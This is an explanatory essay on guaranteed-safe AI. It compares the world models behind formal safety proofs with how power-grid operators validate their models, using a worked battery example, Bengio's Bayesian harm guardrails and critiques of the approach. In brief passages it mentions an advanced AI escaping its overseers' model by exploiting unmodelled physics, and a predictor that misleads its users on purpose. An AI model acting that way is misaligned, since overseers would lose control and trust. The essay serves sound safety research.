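# Keeping the world model accurate in guaranteed-safe AI: evidence from power-grid model validation

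## Guarantees that depend on a model, in AI and on the power grid

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof that the system will never cause a certain kind of harm or an upper limit on the probability that it will. Supporters want AI in critical roles to meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they doubt that testing alone is enough. But the guarantee applies to a mathematical description of the world in which the AI system acts, so it holds in the real world only as far as that description is accurate.

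Electric power engineers have depended on models in a similar way for decades. They cannot black out a region to find out how much strain its grid will bear, so they test a mathematical model of the grid and set operating limits from the results. Some of those models were badly wrong, and large blackouts followed. Binding rules now require the companies that own and run the North American grid to check their models. Their record offers evidence on how people keep a safety-critical model accurate while the system it describes keeps changing, which is still scarce in AI research.

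### The components of guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" and defined such a system by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world outside it. Engineers use it to predict what would happen if the system took a given action. They would not need one if they cared only about the outputs themselves, such as whether a small change to a photograph changes the label an image classifier gives it. Most harm, however, also depends on conditions outside the system. Whether an instruction to open a valve injures someone depends on the pipe, the pressure and who is standing nearby, so a proof about injuries needs a model of all of these.

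The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. An example comes from the program thesis of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the UK research agency that funds work on guaranteed-safe AI. There Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, wrote down a condition that amounts to this:

P( some person comes to harm in WorldModel(AI acts), and the same person does not in WorldModel(AI does nothing) ) < 10⁻⁴

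In words, there must be less than one chance in ten thousand that the AI system harms anyone who would have been fine had it done nothing. The world model appears twice in the formula, and "harm" means only harm in the model.

The verifier is a procedure for producing a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the strongest case, the certificate is a formal proof that covers every input. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation or, if that can't be obtained, an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing time grows. A proof is comparatively easy to check even though finding it may take enormous effort, so a powerful AI can search for a proof and a short, simple program can check it, without anyone having to trust the AI that found it.

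Their Definition 3.1 sets a criterion for each of the three components. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier should show quantitatively that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model should cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively overapproximate them.

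A model overapproximates when it includes more possible futures than the world can produce. For example, an engineer who cannot predict what a pedestrian will do can list everything the pedestrian might do and require the verifier to find the system safe in every case. The guarantee then holds as long as the list includes what the pedestrian actually does. But if the list is too broad, no system can pass, or only systems that do very little can, which is presumably why the definition includes the words "if feasible".

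Dalrymple and colleagues say the detail a world model needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate, and they do not ask for a complete model of the world. They rank ways of building world models by how much safety each would offer. They also accept that a designer's assumptions may hold only part of the time, so they want people to be able to audit the model or monitor its important parts while the system runs.

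### A correct proof about the wrong world

Suppose that a town draws its electricity through a single line, which can safely carry 50 megawatts (MW). The town also has a large battery, and an AI system decides when to charge it and when to discharge it. (Such decisions are among the first uses that Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, proposed for AI on the grid.) The safety specification is that the line never carries more than 50 MW. The world model consists of two statements: the town's own demand never exceeds 40 MW, and the battery does exactly what the AI system orders. The AI system never orders charging above 10 MW. The proof takes one line:

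flow on the line = demand + charging ≤ 40 + 10 = 50 MW

Any proof checker would accept it. Then the residents buy electric cars, and demand on a winter evening reaches 46 MW. The AI system orders 10 MW of charging, as the proof permits, and the line carries 56 MW. The proof contains no error, but one of its premises is now false, so it no longer supports its conclusion that the line is safe. That conclusion can still be true, as on a mild night when demand is 25 MW, but nobody can tell from the certificate whether it is true on a given night.

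A more cautious modeler might have allowed for demand of up to 48 MW. The same argument would then permit only 2 MW of charging, and the line would have stayed within its limit even after the cars arrived. But the town would have given up four-fifths of its charging power every night of the year, including the many nights when the line had spare capacity. Alternatively, the AI system could read a meter on the line and charge only when there is capacity. That is a better design, but the proof would then need a model of the meter, including its delays and faults.

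Suppose next that the engineers notice the growth in demand and revise the figure to 55 MW. The AI system now discharges the battery at 10 MW through every evening peak, which keeps the flow at or below 45 MW, and the new proof is as sound as the old one. This time the other premise is wrong. A grid battery is an inverter-based resource, a plant that connects to the grid through power electronics and whose behavior depends largely on software. Some of these plants cut their output or disconnect when voltage or frequency shifts, according to *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator for the high-voltage grid. A fault many miles away makes the voltage dip, the battery disconnects, and the flow on the line jumps from 45 to 55 MW. A wider range for demand would not have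 helped much, because the error was in the premise about the battery, which nobody had thought to widen.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, makes the general point that a formal specification of the world is itself a model, and that adding detail extends what the model covers without showing that nothing important is left out. The paper allows an exception where people can explicitly bound the part of the world that matters. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a power grid, or anything else an AI system might control, meets that condition.

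The problem also occurs outside invented examples. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested language models by having them write formal models of games and comparing these with reference versions. Of 135 first attempts, 134 passed a mechanical audit of whether the formal model was well formed, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The benchmark is small and handmade, so the proportions may not carry over to other tasks. Errors in the formal model should still affect safety measures in those tasks, because measures such as whether an action is reversible are computed from the model. An invented option or a missing participant changes the result before any planning starts.

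Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI accept that the guarantee depends on the model. In his 2025 essay, Dalrymple wrote that the guarantee holds so long as the setting is "consistent with the mathematical model". The disagreement is over how often that condition will be met and what to do when it is not.

### How grid operators use a model

A power grid connects generators, which produce electricity, to loads, which consume it. The grid stores very little electricity, so production has to match consumption from moment to moment. Operators monitor this balance through frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. Great Britain's control center holds it at 50 (Ahmadi, *Volta programme*), and North American operators hold theirs at 60. When loads draw more than generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure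 behind the current, varies from place to place. Where it falls too low, motors stall and equipment disconnects.

After a sudden disturbance, generators in different regions swing against one another, somewhat like weights joined by springs, and power surges back and forth along the lines between them. Damping reduces these swings, and on a well-damped grid they fade within seconds. If damping is poor, they persist or grow until automatic protection starts to disconnect lines and generators.

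Engineers represent all this with two kinds of model. A steady-state model gives the flows and voltages once the grid has settled. A dynamic model uses equations to describe how generators, their controls and the loads respond over the milliseconds to minutes after a disturbance. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces grid reliability standards under FERC's oversight, and its *Power System Model Validation* (2010) describes what goes into these models. Engineers can't model every appliance separately, so they traditionally treated a whole area's demand as a blend of three idealized types: constant impedance, constant current and constant power. By 2010 many of them considered this approximation inadequate, partly because it leaves out air-conditioner motors that stall when the voltage drops.

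The main safety test built on these models is N-1 security, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one of the N elements in service. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official inquiry into the 2003 blackout, describes this as operating the system so that it stays reliable "even if a contingency occurs", such as the loss of a key generator.

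Suppose three identical lines carry power from one region to another, and each can carry 500 MW in an emergency. Together they could carry 1,500 MW, but if one fails, the other two must take over its share, so an operator who wants N-1 security can send no more than 1,000 MW. Simulations with the dynamic model may lower this limit further. Engineers start from a particular state of the grid, with certain generators running and a certain amount of power on the lines, and simulate a short circuit that takes one line out of service. If the swings fade and the voltages recover, they raise the transfer and repeat the simulation. If the swings grow at 900 MW, the engineers set the limit below that, perhaps at 850 MW to leave a margin, and control-room operators keep the transfer within it.

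NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, in force since April 2024, makes this practice binding. Each reliability coordinator, an organization that oversees the grid across a wide area, must have a documented method for setting limits. The method must include simulated losses of any generator, transmission circuit or transformer, among other equipment, either without a fault or with whichever type of short circuit is more severe. After each simulated loss, flows must stay within emergency ratings and voltages within emergency limits, and there must be no cascading failure. The grid must also meet criteria for voltage stability, for the voltage response just after the event, for damping, and for whether generators stay in step with one another. When engineers work out a stability limit, they may not count on automatic load shedding, the emergency disconnection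 of blocks of customers, so that it stays in reserve for events the simulations missed.

The resulting system operating limits consist of equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits. ReliabilityFirst's *System Operating Limits* (2023) notes that operators use them to judge the grid's condition before and after a contingency. If the grid is within these limits after every simulated loss, operators treat it as secure.

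This is a statement about the model, since no operator tests the real grid by disconnecting every major line in turn. If the real generator controls in the three-line example provide less damping than the modeled ones, the swings might begin to grow at 750 MW. An operator running at 850 MW could then lose stability after a single lightning strike, even though every simulation had shown the grid to be stable. NERC's limits standard requires the coordinator to describe how detailed the study model must be and how much of the neighboring areas it must include, but it leaves the comparison of that model with measurements to other standards.

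Models that are too pessimistic also cause problems. NERC warned in its 2010 paper that optimistic models can lead to unsafe operation and widespread outages, as happened in the western grid in 1996, while pessimistic ones leave lines underused and prompt spending on unneeded equipment. Grid engineers therefore cannot make every assumption as pessimistic as possible, just as the town cannot leave its battery idle.

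The grid's steady-state and dynamic models correspond to the world model in guaranteed-safe AI, and its operating limits and stability criteria correspond to the safety specification, but the grid has no real equivalent of the verifier. Engineers instead run a finite list of simulations. This is closest to what Dalrymple and colleagues call a standardized set of tests, which is level 2 on their 0-to-10 scale for verifiers. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. A formal proof could cover the cases that fall between the simulations, but it would not help when a generator's controls differ from the equations that model them.

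### Two meanings of "verification"

Both fields use the word "verification", but for different activities. In AI, formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. On the grid, model verification is an office task involving equipment documents.

In February 2026 FERC approved NERC's proposed definitions of model validation and model verification. Model validation means "comparing simulation results with measurements" to judge how closely the model reproduces measured behavior. Model verification means "confirming that model structure and parameter values are representative" of a plant's design and settings, which engineers do by reviewing the documentation. Older grid documents use the terms more loosely. For example, the 2010 NERC paper describes comparison with measured data as a form of model verification.

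The town's battery shows how the activities differ. Formal verification is the one-line proof that the flow stays at or below 50 MW. For model verification, an engineer would check in the battery's settings file that the modeled charging limit and response to a voltage dip match what the manufacturer and the installer recorded. For model validation, someone would run an actual disturbance through the model and compare the result with the flow recorded on the line. Only model validation uses measurements of what the equipment did. If a technician changed a setting on site and did not write it down, the proof and the document review could both still succeed.

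### Why the grid is a natural comparison

The power grid has been a proposed application of ARIA's program from early on. In version 1.1 of the program thesis, Dalrymple listed "balancing electricity grids" first among possible early demonstrations. Dalrymple expanded the list of applications in a later edition. The expanded list starts with energy systems and includes real-time dispatch with storage and keeping network models up to date as households install rooftop solar panels, so ARIA was treating the upkeep of a grid model as a problem in its own right. The current thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), still names grid balancing, although the program has turned first to cybersecurity.

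ARIA has also funded PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* project, which studies how AI could coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. According to the project's description, system operators have not adopted the most scalable methods because those methods lack safety guarantees. Operators are still interested in using AI for dispatch. Under its *Volta programme*, Great Britain's system operator, NESO, is working with a unit of Alphabet to improve the instructions that its control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries.

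Guaranteed-safe AI also calls for an attitude close to that of grid operators. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on operations research and generative AI, observes that grid operators do not optimize "on average". They keep certain quantities within fixed limits and require the system to survive any credible failure.

The grid is also a favorable case for keeping a model accurate. Dalrymple wanted early applications to be in areas where the science is settled, where detailed measurement is not a major obstacle, and where the difficulty is mostly that "there's just a lot of moving parts". Power engineers know the physics of their lines and generators well, and they have instruments all over the network. If they still have trouble keeping their models accurate, it is unlikely to be easier for an AI system that acts among people, markets or other software.

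The practical questions for anyone relying on such a guarantee are who validates the model, how often, and how they detect a mismatch between its predictions and what instruments measure. These questions have no obvious answers even for one town and one battery. The company that supplies the AI system wrote the proof, the battery's owner holds the settings, and the network operator holds the measurements from the line. Demand rose gradually over several winters, while an update to the battery's software could change its behavior overnight. Anyone who checked a meter would have seen the growth in demand, but the disconnection would not have appeared in the records until the first deep dip in voltage.

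## The case that a guarantee can account for errors in its model

The two proofs about the town's battery went wrong because each treated a guess as a fact. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI reply that engineers can instead include their uncertainty in the model. The verifier must then establish that the AI system is safe despite that uncertainty. The guarantee may be weaker, or the system may do less, but the guarantee no longer depends on a single guess.

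### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which offers the least safety, to level 5, which offers the most. The levels also differ in who can check the model. Levels 2 and 3 use probabilistic causal models, which specify what influences what and with what probabilities.

| Level | World model | Who can check it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the code | Nobody, because there is no model to inspect |
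| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Anyone can compare its output with events, but nobody can read how it works |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Researchers can test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly written with the help of AI | Human experts in the field audit the whole model |
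| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A proof checker confirms the link to physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | There is no model to audit, only the specification and the proof |

The paper mentions human auditors only at level 3 and the credence test only at level 2. The other entries in the last column follow from the paper's definitions.

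Level 5 suits few specifications. "The AI system never orders more than 10 MW of charging" can hold in every possible world because it concerns only the system's own orders, but "The line never carries more than 50 MW" cannot, because in some possible worlds the residents alone draw 60 MW. Level 4 also has a gap, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Some facts can't be deduced from physics and have to be inferred from data, including the facts about human cells that determine whether a molecule is toxic and the number of cars charging tonight.

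Designers can combine levels in one system. For example, they might model its sensors very strictly and its interactions with people more loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That seems too high for a power grid, because the equation for a neighborhood's demand is an approximation fitted to data, and no proof connects it to fundamental physics. Level 3 is a better match, and it makes the quality of the human audit decisive.

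### Allowing for a set of behaviors

One way to carry doubt into a proof is to list everything that might happen, as with the pedestrian, without saying how likely each possibility is. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. In the paper's formal definition, a world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

Here S is the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Δ(O × S) is the set of all probability distributions over the next observation and world state, and P means that the model returns a set of these distributions. A model that always returns just one is an ordinary probabilistic model. If it returns more than one, the verifier has to use the worst. Suppose the engineers believe the battery's chance of disconnecting in a given hour is between 0 and 1 percent, and have no basis for a narrower range. The model can include the whole range, and the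 verifier will in effect calculate with 1 percent.

The method would have helped the town. If the model allows the battery to disconnect at any moment and demand to reach 55 MW, no way of running the battery satisfies the specification, because the line carries 55 MW whenever the battery drops out at the peak. The verifier therefore issues no certificate, and the engineers learn before deployment that the battery cannot protect the line by itself. If demand never exceeds 48 MW, the cautious plan of charging at no more than 2 MW still passes, because losing a charging battery only lowers the flow.

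Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, defends this approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), which distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that puts a component's temperature below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature is 31, although it is far from exact. A safety proof needs accuracy much more than exactness. The same reasoning answers the complaint that a guarantee would need complete data on the world's initial state, because a range of values is often enough.

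Her most ambitious example is a check on whether a virus can infect people. Predicting the course of an infection would take an impossible amount of measurement and computing. She proposes instead to model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and to treat the virus as safe only if no pair lets it enter a cell. As she says, the test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which is a usual drawback of conservative models.

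Another of Ammann's examples supports the argument less well. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation and modeled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, which shows that a crude abstraction can work. But the robot can lose a point to a modeling error and still win the match, whereas one bad error may break a safety guarantee. Ammann notes that the spring model has no certified limit on its error.

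Dalrymple and colleagues would also use nondeterminism to deal with people. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. A list of possible actions can stay readable, but critics doubt that it can be both complete and narrow enough to be useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted but did not become a co-author, wrote in a comment on Ammann's essay that it was "risible" to claim this was feasible beyond trivial cases. He asked for a demonstration project. The claim is plainly true for a single line and a battery, so the dispute is about how far it extends.

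### A bound on the chance that the model is wrong

The engineers can accept that their list may be incomplete and still obtain a guarantee, if they can quantify how likely that is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a very simple example of the calculation in a footnote.

Let the verifier prove that a policy is safe for n steps in the model, and let e be the highest chance that the model is wrong at any one step. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − e. Given that, it is right at the second step with probability at least 1 − e, so it is right at both with probability at least (1 − e)². After n steps the figure is (1 − e)ⁿ. As long as the model has been right throughout, the world has behaved as the proof assumed and the policy has been safe. Therefore

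P( safe for n steps in the real world ) ≥ (1 − e)ⁿ

The table gives the result for 1,000 steps, or about three and a half days if the AI system sends the battery a new order every five minutes.

| Chance of model error per step (e) | Guaranteed chance of safety, (1 − e)ⁿ | The same if only 1 − ne holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time at each step supports a guarantee of only 37 percent. To reach 99 percent, e, the chance of error at each step, has to be near 0.00001. A limit of one chance in ten thousand, like the one in Dalrymple's example of a specification, would require e to be about one in ten million, even if the proof left no other risk.

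These figures are lower limits. A wrong model does not always lead to harm, as on the mild night when the line had plenty of room, so the system may be much safer than the bound indicates. However, the multiplication requires e to limit the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened yet. If e limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, errors may be spread over time in a way that makes the multiplication invalid. The engineers can then rely only on the weaker bound 1 − ne, which guarantees nothing when e is 0.001.

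A single figure per step also doesn't describe many real errors well. The model is either right or wrong about the undocumented setting in the battery's software from the first day. If the chance that it is wrong is 5 percent, the first step alone requires an e of 0.05. Applying that figure to all 1,000 steps produces a guarantee of practically zero, although the model has a 95 percent chance of being right the whole time. For lasting errors, it makes more sense to give one probability for the entire period.

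Proponents suggest verifying the system repeatedly for short periods, which keeps n small. Over twelve steps, or one hour, even an e of 0.001 leaves a guarantee of almost 0.99. But if the engineers renew the certificate every hour without checking the model, the hourly guarantees multiply, and the guarantee after 1,000 steps is back at 0.37. Short periods improve the long-run figure only if a person or runtime monitor checks the model between renewals.

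Above all, the formula gives no way to find e. The footnote assumes there is "reason to believe" that the model is wrong with at most a certain probability. The bound turns that confidence in the model into confidence in the system, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the proof, for instance from comparing the model's predictions with measurements.

### A probability distribution over models

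Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for a whole distribution of models learned from data, and this is the approach that Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the framework, has pursued. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start with a list of candidate theories about how the world works. Each theory has a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates it as data arrive:

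P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

Before an AI system acts, a guardrail uses the updated probabilities, called the posterior, to estimate the chance that the action will cause harm. It blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. "Harm" can be any yes-or-no event that the designers choose.

Averaging the theories' risk estimates, weighted by their posteriors, is the obvious approach but isn't safe enough. The paper explains why by imagining a committee in which every member has a theory that fits the data and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the right member is in a minority, the average can be too low even when that member warns of harm. If the committee uses its most worried member's estimate, it may overestimate the risk but will never underestimate it.

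In the town example, demand is 55 MW and the AI system plans to discharge the battery through the evening peak. Under Theory A, which has a posterior of 95 percent, the battery stays connected through voltage dips and the chance of overloading the line is 0.001. Under Theory B, which has a posterior of 5 percent, the battery drops out and the chance is 0.05. The average, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.0035. A guardrail with a limit of 0.01 would therefore allow the plan if it used the average but block it if it used the higher estimate from Theory B. If Theory B is true, the average understates the chance of an overload by a factor of about 14.

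Bengio and colleagues take the maximum only over plausible theories, because some far-fetched theory always predicts disaster and including it would block every action. In the simpler of their two settings, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm, which in the town example is B (0.05 × 0.05 is more than 0.95 × 0.001). They prove that after enough observations, the true chance of harm is no greater than the chance this theory predicts. The result does not specify how many observations are enough.

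Data from a power grid are not independent draws, and neither are data from an AI system that changes its behavior as it learns. For this harder setting the paper ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory on a shortlist if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of all theories ranked at or above it. The main result is that

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) on the shortlist

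holds at all times at once with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory.

The proof starts from the fact that, if the true theory produced the data, the reciprocal of its posterior does not rise on average. The chance of its posterior ever falling below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. The combined posterior in the shortlist rule cannot exceed 1, so a theory whose posterior stays above α always makes the list. The true theory is therefore on the list with probability at least 1 − δ, and when it is, the highest harm estimate on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

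This has an advantage over the bound in the footnote, because δ covers the system's whole lifetime and does not grow with the number of steps. But the risk from permitted actions still adds up. If the limit on the probability of harm is 0.1 per action, a system that took 25 actions at the limit would have a 93 percent chance of causing harm at some point.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an invented gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever's average payout depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values. If a payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended. A game lasted at most 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At high α, it also usually underestimated the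 risk of levers whose true chance of an explosion was 50 percent.

The theorem applies only at the cautious end of this range. Ten hidden values make 1,024 equally likely theories, so the true one has a prior of about 0.001. For the bound to hold with 95 percent probability, α must be below about 0.00005. The experiment confirms that the guardrail can be safe, but it also shows how much the guarantee can reduce usefulness, even in a toy problem where the designers knew that the true theory was on their list.

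### If the true theory is not among the candidates

All of these harm bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero. If it is missing, Bengio and colleagues show that in the simpler setting the posterior settles on the candidates closest to the truth in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The harm bound does not automatically carry over to this case. A theory can be closest overall because it predicts ordinary days very well, and still be wrong about the rare day that matters. If every candidate for the town gives a disconnection almost no probability, more data will sharpen the demand forecast, but even the most pessimistic candidate will still put the risk of disconnection near zero.

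The natural remedy is to include more theories, but this also has a drawback because of the condition on α. A common choice of prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, its prior can be as low as about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α must be smaller still. At first, the shortlist will then contain almost every theory anyone could write, including very alarming ones. Data can shorten it fairly quickly, since each observation that favors the truth by a factor of two cancels one bit. But data remove only theories that predicted something different from what happened. A theory that matches the truth on every ordinary day and differs only in a deep voltage dip stays on the list until one occurs. Until then, the guardrail would be right to remain cautious about such dips, and the operator would have to accept that caution, possibly for years.

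The method similarly cannot always distinguish harm from an instrument's reading of it, a limitation the paper discusses. Suppose one theory defines harm as an overloaded line and another defines it as a meter reading above 50 MW. As long as the meter works, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data can separate them. The shortlist can keep both, so the guardrail can at least avoid actions that would interfere with the meter, provided that the true theory counts such interference as harm.

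Another open problem, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that nobody can compute these posteriors exactly for a realistic set of theories, and a neural network that approximates them will make its own errors. They also hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, which might remove the requirement that one candidate describe everything correctly.

### The 2026 successor

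Bengio's group has since taken up the problem of the imperfect approximation. LawZero, a nonprofit research organization, is building Scientist AI, a system meant to predict without having goals, and expects to use it as a guardrail for AI agents. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They train a predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language and forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after its predictions are used.

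The new theorem limits something different from the 2024 bounds. It concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a chosen harm above a threshold even behind its guardrail:

P( training yields a dangerous predictor ) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small, because nothing in training rewards such errors. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

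For the accuracy of the world model, the assumptions matter more than the theorem. Like the 2024 paper, the paper assumes that at least one of the candidate causal models is correct. It now gives a reason to expect this, which is that the candidates include anything people can express in language, mathematics or computer code. It also assumes that every future event will follow a mechanism that was already at work in the past. That is reasonable for the laws of physics, but grid engineers model whole plants, and at that level a battery with new software has a new mechanism. The assumption could still hold if the candidates were detailed enough to cover the software and the people who change it, but they would be far harder to learn.

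The authors state that their guarantee is relative to the posterior and not to the real world, and they leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to recognize the relevant hazards. They also exclude harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. When LawZero announced the paper, it likewise described the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions. The work therefore strengthens the argument that a predictor will not mislead its users on purpose, but the guarantee still does not cover the kind of error made by the town's engineers, whom no one misled.

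### Replies to the charge that the world is too complex

Critics often object that no model can capture enough of the real world to support a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

They answer first that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. Agustín Martínez Suñé made a related point in response to the critic Andrew Dickson, saying that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero. Ammann likewise argues that complete certainty and mere estimates are not the only options, since a proof can establish an upper limit of, say, 1 percent on the chance of overheating. This reply answers anyone who thinks that a guarantee must mean perfect safety, but it only partly answers the charge of complexity, because the 1 percent limit is only as reliable as the list of behaviors, the value of e or the set of candidate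 theories behind it.

Their next reply is that sufficiently accurate models must be possible if advanced AI can become as dangerous as feared. In many scenarios where people lose control of AI, the system carries out complicated plans very reliably, and to do that it would need an accurate picture of the world.

This argument is ingenious but proves less than it seems to. The operator's model has to be right about every route to a blackout, while a saboteur needs to understand only one and can choose one that works despite gaps in his knowledge. The AI's picture of the world might also exist only as billions of numbers that nobody can read, which would make it a level 1 model at best, whereas the proponents want people to audit the model. The argument also doesn't cover accidents, which nobody plans. Ammann limits the approach to AI systems that cannot yet discover and exploit new physical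 principles, because an AI that could do so might find ways to act that its overseers' model leaves out.

She is more persuasive on how people might build good models in time. She expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and search for surprising counterexamples, while human experts write and audit the model. She does not want to automate the work fully, since an AI's mistakes or bad intentions could then enter the model unnoticed.

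The remaining reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing. The town example supports this. Both false premises were written down, and an engineer who knew about batteries could have quickly objected to the second. A test of the AI system during the previous winter would have depended on the same level of demand, but that assumption would have been unstated.

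Dalrymple and colleagues go further and say that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any method. But methods differ in how much they assume. A relay that disconnects the line when the current gets too high doesn't need a forecast of demand or a model of the battery. It does need working sensors and switches, and the town loses power when it disconnects the line. Still, its assumptions are far fewer and easier to check than those of a full world model, so using a full world model is justified only if it allows the system to do more.

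Ammann concedes part of the objection by limiting where the approach should apply. Like Dalrymple, she favors fields where the science is settled, such as electrical grids, and she adds that chaotic dynamics should not dominate them. She does not recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their actions average out. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating because advocates cite narrow, well-understood fields to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that guarantees are needed.

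The proponents themselves chose the grid as a test, and even there averaging has limits. Demand on an ordinary evening is fairly easy to forecast because differences among ten thousand households' choices largely cancel out. But if ten thousand batteries have the same software setting, the same dip in voltage can disconnect them all at once.

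## The case that the world model is the weakest part of the guarantee

Engineers can put the batteries' shared setting into a model only if they know about it. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI think that people modeling the physical world will normally be unaware of some facts like this, and that listing more possibilities or adding error bounds won't solve the problem. They mostly accept that the proofs would be correct, but argue that nobody can build a world model accurate enough to make the proofs useful, at least for the dangers that motivate the research.

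### The guarantees that Dickson considers out of reach

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticizes the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues and an earlier proposal by two of those colleagues, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Dickson predicts that no one will soon have a proof that a DNA synthesizer cannot make anything harmful, that a drone will never hurt anyone, or that a chatbot will never misinform. Engineers can estimate how often such machines fail, but he does not consider an estimate a guarantee.

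Dickson begins by noting that no one sells a drone that provably cannot crash. Such a drone would be valuable with or without advanced AI, so if the proofs were practical, someone should already have produced one. The nearest thing he finds is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proofs did not cover the physical landing or hardware faults such as a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

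Omohundro, replying under Dickson's post, thought the past was a poor guide because attackers would soon be more capable and AI would make proofs much easier to produce. He was right about the proofs, but easier proofs about the software would not have reduced the four-fifths of the risk on Mars that came from other sources.

Biology is Dickson's main example of a system too complex to model. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person, he argues, researchers would have to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind simulated twenty minutes of a single cell with two billion atoms, and its developers had chosen an unusually simple cell to keep the work manageable. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds described the gap as "a thousand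 years of progress in microbiology". He added that biologists had recently found RNA that assembles itself into rectangles in the gut, and that they had little idea what it does there. A model built before that discovery would have left this RNA out, however much computing power was available.

Even a complete set of equations would need data on initial conditions. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain. The map took years and filled 1.4 petabytes, and people had to correct its errors by hand. At that rate a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson concludes that data on initial conditions will be unavailable for most of the threats that matter.

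Human behavior is a further difficulty because modelers may not know whom to model. A chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech, on social media or in an email to a stranger, and whether it misleads anyone depends on who reads it and where. The specification is also unclear, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

### Asking a narrower question

Proponents reply that Dickson demands far more precision than a safety proof needs. Ammann, for example, distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A reader of Dickson's post similarly complained that he had attacked a stronger proposal than anyone had made. The original idea was a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body.

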